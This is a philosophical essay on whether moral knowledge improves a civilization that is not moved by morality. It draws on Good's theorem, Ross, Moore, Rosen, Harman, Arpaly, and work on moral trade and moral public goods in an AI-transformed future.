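An unmoved civilization picks project A for the extra payoff, whether or not it knows the moral truth. If we judge only by outcomes, the knowing civilization is therefore no better or worse than the ignorant one. This would be so even if A were a moral disaster, as killing the chickens may be.

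Knowledge helps a civilization act on whatever concern it already has, including hostile concern. If *w* is 0.05, learning which project is good raises the value of the civilization's best choice from 10 to 14. The increase is the same if *w* is −0.05, because the civilization can now pick out the bad project. Good's theorem applies equally to both cases, and it shows that information helps those who have it get what they want, even if that is terrible for everybody else.

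Good assumed that learning changes what you believe but not what you want, so the theorem need not conflict with the behaviour of people who avoid moral arguments, even when listening would take no effort. Suppose a civilization has a *w* of zero, and that learning the moral truth would raise it to 0.05. It would then choose the good project and receive 9 instead of 10. That is a loss of 1 by its present standards, so it has a reason to avoid learning the truth. A civilization that expected to remain unmoved would have no reason to pay for moral research, except perhaps curiosity.

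The example treats a civilization as a single agent with one motive besides its own payoff. Real civilizations trade with and threaten one another, and they contain minorities who may care more than the rest, so knowledge could also affect a civilization's behaviour in other ways.

### Being unsure and being mistaken

The even odds in the example make ignorance look safer than it usually is, because when the odds are uneven, ignorance weakens the effect of moral motives without removing it. Suppose an ignorant civilization thinks there is a 60% chance that B is the good project. B's expected moral value is then +20, and a civilization with a *w* above 0.05 will choose it. If its estimate is well founded, it will do good more often than harm, though much less good on average than if it knew which project was good. A hostile civilization with a *w* below −0.05 will choose C for the same reason.

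Confident error is much worse. If a civilization with a *w* of 0.05 is sure that B is the good project when it is actually C, it will choose B, and the moral result will be −100. Inquisitors who burned heretics to save souls may have been in this position. Correcting the civilization's belief would improve the result by 200, more than the truth would add for a civilization that was merely unsure.

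Moral beliefs don't affect how an unmoved civilization acts, so it would gain nothing from the correction, but it would not have made the mistake either. A civilization that cares about morality and has it badly wrong can therefore do more harm than one that doesn't care, whether or not the indifferent civilization knows the moral truth.

### Civilizations that want what is bad

Some people doubt that *w* could ever be negative. According to an old view in philosophy, anyone who pursues something must see some good in it. On this view, a person who seems to want evil has mistaken it for something good, and moral knowledge might correct the mistake.

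Michael Stocker argued against such views in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He thought what attracts us differs from what we find good more often than philosophers admit. People who are exhausted or in despair can lose interest in things they still believe are good. People who are furious, jealous or rejected often want precisely to harm someone, and need not think the harm would do any good.

Simon Blackburn gives the example of Satan, who recognises what is good and sets himself against it. In *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's Satan resolves, "Evil be thou my good." *Moral Motivation and the Devil* (2014) uses Milton's Satan as a counterexample to internalism because he knows what is right but is not moved to do it. A simple internalist can reply that Satan feels remorse and considers repenting before he makes his resolution, so, like Ruth, he may have some motivation to do right.

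If Satan secretly loves the good but is confused about what it is, teaching him ethics should reform him. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) denies that he loves the good and argues that such agents are just lovers of success in action. If that is correct, a better understanding of ethics would only help Satan choose his targets.

Satan and everyone who acts from spite are probably not all confused about what is good, but most hostility is not directed at goodness. A nation that hates its neighbours wants them to suffer, so it needs to know what makes them suffer. Knowing that suffering is bad doesn't help it. The Daleks would want to exterminate everyone else just as much if exterminating them were morally neutral. In the example, the Daleks' satisfaction belongs in their own payoff, and their *w* could be zero.

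A negative *w* requires a stranger desire, a de dicto desire to do whatever is bad. A teenager who does things because adults disapprove of them has a motive a little like this. It is hard to think of a civilization that has lived by such a desire, whereas many people want, at least slightly, to do what is right. So positive and negative values of *w* are symmetrical in the example but probably not in the real world.

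We can put this in numbers. If a civilization has a probability *p* of having a *w* above 0.01, and a probability *q* of having one below −0.01, then moral knowledge changes the expected moral result by

100 × (*p* − *q*).

If the knowledge has a 30% chance of producing concern, a 5% chance of producing hostility, and a 65% chance of changing nothing, its expected value is +25. These percentages are invented, but the expected value is positive as long as concern is more likely than hostility and the two would have equally large effects.

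Competition does not obviously favour hostility, either. A hostile civilization gives up 1 to do harm, just as a kind one gives up 1 to do good. If this sacrifice slows the growth of a kind lineage, it also slows the growth of a hostile one, and competition would push both towards indifference.

### Whether unused moral knowledge is worth having

If the outcomes are the same, the knowing civilization could still be better just because its members understand more. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross defended a principle that seems to imply this. He compared two states of the universe that were equal in virtue, in pleasure, and in how much of the pleasure went to the virtuous. In one, people understood far more about the nature and laws of the universe, and Ross thought nobody could doubt that this one was better.

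The only things Ross could find that were good in themselves were virtue, pleasure, knowledge, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and combinations of these. He used a similar pair of worlds to argue for virtue against hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* describes how the argument might go. The hedonist objects that we may prefer the virtuous world because virtuous people tend to produce more pleasure. Ross could answer that we can imagine more disease in that world, so that both worlds contain the same amount of pleasure. The hedonist can reply that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure.

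A hedonist could make the same objection about knowledge, which usually leads to better medicine and better crops. The unmoved civilization is an unusually good test case because its moral knowledge never leads to anything, so we don't have to invent a disease to cancel out the benefits. Someone who fully understands that nobody's life is any different, and still thinks the knowing civilization is better, must think that the knowledge is good in itself.

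Ross's example was about the laws of the universe, but his reasons extend to ethics. He held that knowledge of general principles is worth more than knowledge of isolated facts, and that it is better the more it explains. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) similarly reports that many writers give the highest value to knowledge that applies across times and places and explains many other things we know. In a lecture, Hurka (2024) contrasts knowing a fundamental scientific law with knowing how many blades of grass are in a lawn. Knowing a principle that explained why cruelty, betrayal and theft are all wrong would be much more like knowing the scientific law. Its value should not depend on anyone using it, since we don't value knowledge about distant galaxies any less for never having helped anyone.

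G. E. Moore gives a reason to treat moral knowledge differently. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he describes a man who sees the beautiful qualities of a picture and knows that they are beautiful, but feels nothing. Moore thinks we would not give this man's state of mind the highest praise. In his view, the knowledge and the emotion each have little or no value alone, but together they are very valuable. He calls this kind of combination an organic unity, meaning a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

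Knowledge of right and wrong seems more like knowledge of beauty than knowledge of galaxies. There is no particular way we ought to feel about the mass of a star, but someone who knows that a stranger's agony is terrible and feels nothing seems to lack a response they ought to have. If Moore is right, the records in Amorality's morality departments have very little value until somebody cares about what they contain.

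Hurka's comparison of knowledge with achievement supports a position in between. When we know something, our minds match the world, and when we achieve something, we make the world match a goal we have formed. An unmoved civilization has the first kind of match with respect to morality but not the second, so we could reasonably say that it has one good thing and lacks another.

Other theories of value give different answers. For a hedonist, the two civilizations are equally good if they contain the same pleasure and pain. If people benefit only from getting what they want, the knowledge benefits only those who wanted it, such as Amorality's curious scientists. Ross later came to value intellectual activity more than knowledge. On that view, a civilization that reasoned brilliantly about ethics but reached false conclusions might be nearly as admirable as one that reached the truth.

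Even if Ross was right about the two universes, the value that knowledge adds is probably small compared with what else is at stake. He thought virtue was infinitely better than knowledge, so he would have given up everything Amorality has learned for a slight improvement in its people's motives. Many philosophers find that ranking too extreme, but they could still think that a large body of unused moral knowledge would not make up for a single avoidable famine.

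### Whether knowing makes it worse

We often blame people more when they knew their actions were wrong. If that is fair, the knowing civilization may be more guilty than the ignorant one even if it does no more harm.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks moral ignorance can excuse people completely. Harman (2011) sets out his argument in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* before rejecting it. The argument starts with a factual mistake, in which Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. If she is not to blame for her false belief, she is not to blame for poisoning him. Rosen thinks the same holds for ignorance of right and wrong. People have a duty to take reasonable care over their beliefs by asking questions and stopping to think. If they have done this and still don't realise an act is wrong, they are blameless when they do it.

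One of Rosen's examples is a slaveholder in the ancient world, where slaves were often prisoners of war and nobody had to believe that they were inferior. In *Moral Testimony Only Goes So Far* (Harman, 2019), the slaveholder thinks that slavery is awful and that he is lucky his side won, since he might otherwise have become a slave himself. He knows all the ordinary facts, but it has not occurred to him that keeping slaves is wrong, and nobody around him has ever suggested it. According to Rosen, he is not to blame.

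A second slaveholding civilization might differ from this one in that its members know slavery is wrong. The slaves live and die in the same way in both. Rosen's view excuses the ignorant civilization and seems to condemn the knowing one.

However, it may not condemn the second if its members are thoroughly unmoved. Rosen thinks that all blame traces back to clear-eyed akrasia, which is doing something while fully aware that you have *most reason* to do something else. As Harman points out, this means Rosen counts people as ignorant if they know an act is wrong but don't realise that moral considerations outweigh the others. Hume's knave, who admits that he is being unjust but asks why that should matter to him, might be ignorant in this sense, and so might a whole civilization of knaves. By Rosen's standard, they would be guilty only if they knew they had most reason to free their slaves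 and kept them anyway.

Harman denies that moral ignorance excuses people in the way Rosen supposes. She describes a man raised in a Mafia family who sincerely believes that he owes loyalty to the family and nothing to outsiders, and who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay for protection. Even if he has thought about morality as carefully as most of us do, Harman finds it very implausible that he is blameless. She proposes that we have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions, and that we are often to blame for failing to believe them, even if we have handled our beliefs responsibly. On this view, people who grew up surrounded by bad moral views are unlucky because their circumstances have made them worse people.

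This seems harsh on the slaveholder, who could hardly have been expected to arrive at abolitionism on his own. Harman can answer that he knew what slavery did to people, and that this was already enough evidence against it. She also borrows Nomy Arpaly's account of blame, on which we are to blame for an action if it results from our caring too little about what matters, such as other people's suffering. On this account, the slaveholder is to blame whatever his opinion of slavery, because he knew about the suffering and cared too little about it.

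If Harman is right, the ignorant civilization is no less blameworthy than the knowing one, and it may be more so. Both slaveholding civilizations treat people terribly, but the knowing one has at least met its obligation to believe the truth. Harman also suggests that believing an act is wrong because of some consideration, such as the pain it causes, is itself a way of caring about that consideration. This fits ordinary people better than the scientists of Amorality, who are supposed to have the belief without any concern.

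Knowing wrongdoers may seem worse partly because we can infer more about their motives. If people learn that slavery is wrong and carry on, we can be fairly sure that they don't care much about doing right. Ignorant people might have stopped if someone had told them. But the two civilizations we are comparing have the same motives, so the ignorant one would have carried on even if it had been told.

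The choice between the three projects is different, because there the ignorant civilization has an excuse. Given what it knew, B was as likely to be dreadful as wonderful, and a decent civilization would also have chosen A. The knowing civilization could have done an enormous amount of good by giving up 1, and it declined. It seems much more open to blame, although both civilizations have the same poor character and did the same thing with the same result.

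That excuse depends on the evidence being evenly balanced, and on the civilization not having caused that balance itself. Harman discusses Michele Moody-Adams's point that whole groups may fail to see that a practice is wrong because they benefit from it and don't want to see. A civilization that had avoided the subject for centuries could not claim to be as innocent as one that had looked hard and found nothing. Being unsure is also a weaker excuse than being mistaken. Harman contrasts Anne with Alice, who thinks there is an even chance that the white powder is cyanide and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. Nobody would excuse Alice because she didn't know. An ignorant civilization that chose project B for fun would be in her position.

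Even if people are more to blame, their world may not be worse, because blame may concern only how we should respond to people. Moore, however, thought that enjoying something evil is considerably worse if you know it is evil than if you make no judgement about it. On his view, a civilization that relished its cruelty would be worse if it knew the cruelty was evil than if it made no judgement. But he thought that falsely believing the evil thing to be good also makes matters worse, so his view does not favour all forms of ignorance.

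### Huckleberry Finn

People can also be moved by what matters without knowing that it matters. Arpaly's best-known example is the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is a white boy in the slaveholding South who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has been taught, and sincerely believes, that helping a slave escape is stealing. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds that he can't do it and lies to protect his friend. He concludes that he is weak and wicked.

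Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral praise. His desire to do what is right, combined with his false beliefs about what that is, inclines him to betray Jim. In her reading, he stops because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time together, even though he never concludes that slavery is wrong. He cares de re about something that is in fact morally important.

A civilization of people like Huck would be an exception to the pattern of the three projects. An ignorant civilization always chose A because it could be moved only by the moral value of B and C, and it didn't know which was which. If its members cared directly about whatever made one of the projects good, they could choose that project without ever learning that it was good. They would do better than a civilization that had worked out all of ethics but wasn't moved by it, and on Arpaly's account they would also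 deserve more credit.

Still, a civilization could not safely rely on motives like Huck's instead of moral knowledge. Huck nearly turns Jim in, and he might well have done so if he had known Jim less well or had a stronger conscience. He also sympathizes with Jim because they have shared a raft. He might not have sympathized with a man he had never met, let alone a chicken, and the same feelings could have led him to hide a friend who had committed murder. If Huck had learned that slavery was wrong, his conscience would have stopped opposing his sympathy, and he would have had a reason to help the slaves he didn't know.

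## How a little moral motivation could make knowledge count

A civilization that gave morality a weight *w* of exactly zero would gain nothing from knowing what is good, but few real populations are likely to be so uniform. Some people care more about morality than others, people get richer, laws change incentives, and children don't always want what their parents wanted. Such differences and changes could make moral knowledge useful even without WAM-convergence, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is unlikely.

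### When people have more than they can use

If Ruth had to choose between her own dinner and a stranger's, she would probably choose her own. But a second dinner would be worth less to her than the first, and a tenth would be worth nothing. Dinners for strangers keep their value, because each one can go to somebody else who is hungry. So if Ruth became rich enough, even a weak concern for strangers might guide most of her spending.

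MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this argument for a future in which advanced AI has made the people who run society millions or even billions of times richer than we are. To see how it works, suppose Ruth spends *x* dollars a year on herself and *y* on other people, and her satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.005*y*.

Another dollar spent on herself adds about 1/(2√*x*), which falls below 0.005 once *x* passes 10,000. So she gives nothing away if she has $10,000, but if she has $1 million, she keeps $10,000 and gives away the other 99%, even though she cares no more about strangers. Her beliefs about what is good then determine where almost all her money goes, so it matters a great deal whether they are true.

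MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos's resources, most will go to the wants that are slowest to be satisfied. But those wants may be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves, or a bigger galactic art installation than a rival's. If each dollar spent on shrines added 0.006 to Ruth's satisfaction, she would never give anything away, however rich she became. An ideology could absorb her money in the same way.

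The very rich provide a rough test. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. The Spokesman-Review's *Forbes reveals world's richest people of 2026* (2026) puts their wealth at $20.1 trillion, while Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, puts it at $15.1 trillion. If they still give $50 billion, the share is about 5% on the higher figure and 7% on the lower.

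The figure for giving is rougher. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the convergence essay, MacAskill (2025) starts from an estimate that people with over $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and he assumes they gave in proportion. He also points out that they probably reinvest most of their income, so gifts may make up 20 to 50% of what they spend. If they eventually give their savings away, 6% is too low. The sample is also biased because it excludes people who gave away nearly everything and are no longer billionaires.

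Still, the figures give little reason to think that great wealth makes most people philanthropists. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), people today behave roughly as if they set aside a fixed share of their resources for good causes, however much good the money would do. A richer civilization of such people would give more in total, but not a larger share. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the share to grow, but they don't think the argument shows that most resources will go to altruistic ends, let alone the right ones.

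### Buying a better future from people who don't care

People who care about what is good could also pay those who don't. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ.

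Paul has moral motives of his own, but someone in his position need not have any. Ord points out that Victoria could simply pay people to become vegetarians. Even Hume's knave might accept the money, so only the person paying has to know what is good and care about it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a much larger trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the small group all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority has little use for the other galaxies.

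The minority could be very small. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider groups as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. But they weight people by power, so the number of people who share power matters. Suppose each powerful person has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting the correct moral view and being moved by it. If eight billion people shared power, thousands of them would probably do so, but a ruling council of 1,000 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including even one such person.

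Trade can also help groups that would otherwise fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists who want to eliminate them because of the suffering they contain. If each side has a 50% chance of a total victory worth 100, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists might offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. Each side might then get 60 for certain. Such bargains favour whoever has more power, as Tomasik admits, and being right about ethics does not get a group better terms.

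Trade works poorly between groups that both want unlimited resources. The deal over the Milky Way depends on the majority being content with one galaxy. If it wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with shrines, it would value the billionth galaxy as much as the first, and would have no reason to give one up for little in return. The groups might find something that satisfies both, as when people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom create beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal use of resources is very specific, a compromise may be nearly worthless to both.

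Groups with similar values can be especially bad trading partners. Two people who value worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Some agents would also rather fight than trade. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter available, half of it would be worth *M*²/4 to this agent, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth *M*²/2 on average.

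Even when both sides want a deal, they have to trust each other. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really given up meat, and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Ord thinks penalties can help with the first problem but not the second. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to enforce. Distance could still be a problem, because Tomasik calculates that messages from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and replies would take just as long. He thinks it would be easiest to divide everything up before anyone left, though the settlers might not keep the same aims for billions of years.

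### When caring makes people vulnerable

Trade gives indifferent people a reason to do good, because somebody will pay for it, but the same willingness to pay also gives them a reason to threaten harm. In Forethought's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. The victim either loses resources to a project he thinks is worthless or risks letting the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better if the person threatening him had never existed.

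If nobody cared what happened to the animals, there would be no point in threatening to hurt them. A motivated minority could therefore make the future worse than it would be if everyone were indifferent.

MacAskill illustrates the stakes with a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% to produce as much good as possible. If harms count as much as benefits, this future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of what it could have been. If harms count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than if nothing existed at all.

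People could lose a great deal to threats even if nobody carried them out. Those with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they might give up most of their resources under threat without gaining any by making threats themselves. Existing laws forbid threats of violence but permit many others, and MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept a system that reliably prevented the worst ones. They admit that they have not studied the problem in depth. If threats could be prevented, they think compromise would achieve most of the possible value unless people with the correct view wanted unlimited resources.

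### Making it pay to do what is right

Ord points out that governments already give people non-moral reasons to act morally, for example by sending murderers to prison. An indifferent civilization that knew which acts were wrong could tax or punish them, and its members might then behave as well as the residents of Amoralsville do.

But somebody has to want such laws. People completely indifferent to morality would support laws against theft and murder, because they don't want to be robbed or killed, and they wouldn't need moral knowledge to see the advantage. They would have no such reason to punish cruelty to chickens. Even an expert on ethics among them would have no reason to propose that law unless somebody paid her to.

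If many people care a little, the prospects are much better. Ruth might refuse to give $100 to famine relief but vote for a tax that takes $100 from everyone in town, because thousands of other people would then contribute too. Forethought traces this idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who observed in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. Forethought calls things that many people want for moral reasons "moral public goods."

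Forethought works through an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Here *x* is what each person spends on basic needs and comforts, and *y* is what they spend on private projects they never tire of, such as simulations of themselves. *g* is everyone's total spending on something they all think is good, such as new civilizations full of flourishing people. Each person values a dollar for their own projects five billion times as much as a dollar for the shared good.

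| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar someone contributes comes with a dollar from each of the others. The total of $10 billion is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person, which is twice what they would get from spending a dollar on their own projects. They therefore all prefer to fund the shared good, even though their selfish wants have no limit. If there were fewer than five billion people, they would prefer to fund their own projects.

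If everyone in the example cared twice as much about the shared good, its funding would rise by less than 1%, because it already receives nearly all the money. But if they changed their minds about what was good, they would redirect $99 trillion. Once people can act together, whether they are right about what is good may matter more than how strongly they are motivated.

However, each person would do even better if everyone else paid and she didn't. Forethought finds that this problem is surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, since people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good and avoid paying for it. It therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can collect taxes. But people who always set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes would not choose to contribute more just because others matched them.

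People might also agree to fund the wrong things, such as excessive punishments for wrongdoers. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a nationalist who cares 100 times as much about benefits to her nation as about benefits to the world. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people belong to her nation and share her outlook, she will prefer a national fund to a global one, because the national fund has a tenth as many contributors but she values what it buys 100 times as much.

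Payments can backfire too. Ord mentions that someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop, though he thinks people would withdraw such offers if they did more harm than good. He also thinks incentives could eventually become unnecessary. Aristotle thought we become just by doing just acts, even if we first do them for the wrong reasons. If he was right, people who behave well for money or out of fear may eventually do so because they care.

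### Leaving knowledge for people who might use it

The records in Amorality's morality departments are of no use to the people who wrote them, but if a later generation came to care about what is right, it could start from centuries of research. The records would have to survive, and the people who found them would have to be able to understand them and be free to act on them.

The successors could even be nonhuman. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduce a thought experiment in which humanity dies out and intelligent life evolves again many millions of years later. Christiano suggests asking whether we could leave a message that would reliably help. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization.

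The message might not convince its recipients. Forethought compares someone acting on the conclusions of their far more reflective self to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE hearing about the importance of online privacy. A record of conclusions alone could seem just as baffling to people who had not worked through the arguments.

The successors might also arrive too late. In the past, rulers died and could not fully control what the next generation valued. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove both limits. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions had not changed. A dictator might live indefinitely as a digital mind and fill the government with copies of himself. Rulers could also design the next generation to agree with them, so that nobody would want to change anything. A library of moral truths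 would then not make much difference.

MacAskill thinks events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, by about a third, so he does not expect everything to be settled soon. A generation that cared about morality could try to use the same technology to make its indifferent descendants do what is right. But if ancient slaveholders had been able to control their descendants this way, we might still have slavery.

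### When self-interest is enough

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) contrasts two reasons for optimism. One is that altruists will use their influence to create a valuable world. The other is that people whose lives matter will bargain for what they want for themselves, and so create a world that is good to live in. This bargaining requires neither moral motivation nor moral knowledge.

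Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, but people trading for their own benefit have made it far richer than it was a few centuries ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse think self-interest could likewise make the future vastly better than the present. But they doubt it would bring us close to the best future we could have, because hitting such a narrow target without aiming at it would be a remarkable coincidence.

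It might not be a coincidence if only wellbeing matters and, as Sinhababu and Rawlette think, we can tell that an experience is good by having it. People looking for the best lives for themselves might then all discover the same wonderful experiences. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds quite unlike ours, and self-interested people would have no reason to create such minds, or to create more happy people than suited them. They might even create digital servants with bad lives, if the servants were useful.

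Other aims could overlap with the good too. Almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, and these may be valuable in themselves. But people who want something only as a means tend to stop when they have enough of it. Someone who buys books to be well-read will probably own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

Whether self-interest is enough depends partly on how good a future we are hoping for. MacAskill calls a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If value keeps growing with the number of flourishing lives, a peaceful and prosperous solar system might have only a tiny fraction of that value. But MacAskill also describes a person who thinks that if she and her friends and family live well, and the future isn't abjectly bad,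 things are about as good as they can get. Self-interest might well give her what she wants, with or without moral discovery.

But even a merely good future may require more than self-interest. Chickens would still be left out of any bargaining, and people could design digital servants that never complained. If there were enough such beings and their lives were bad enough, the future could be terrible overall even though everyone with power was content.
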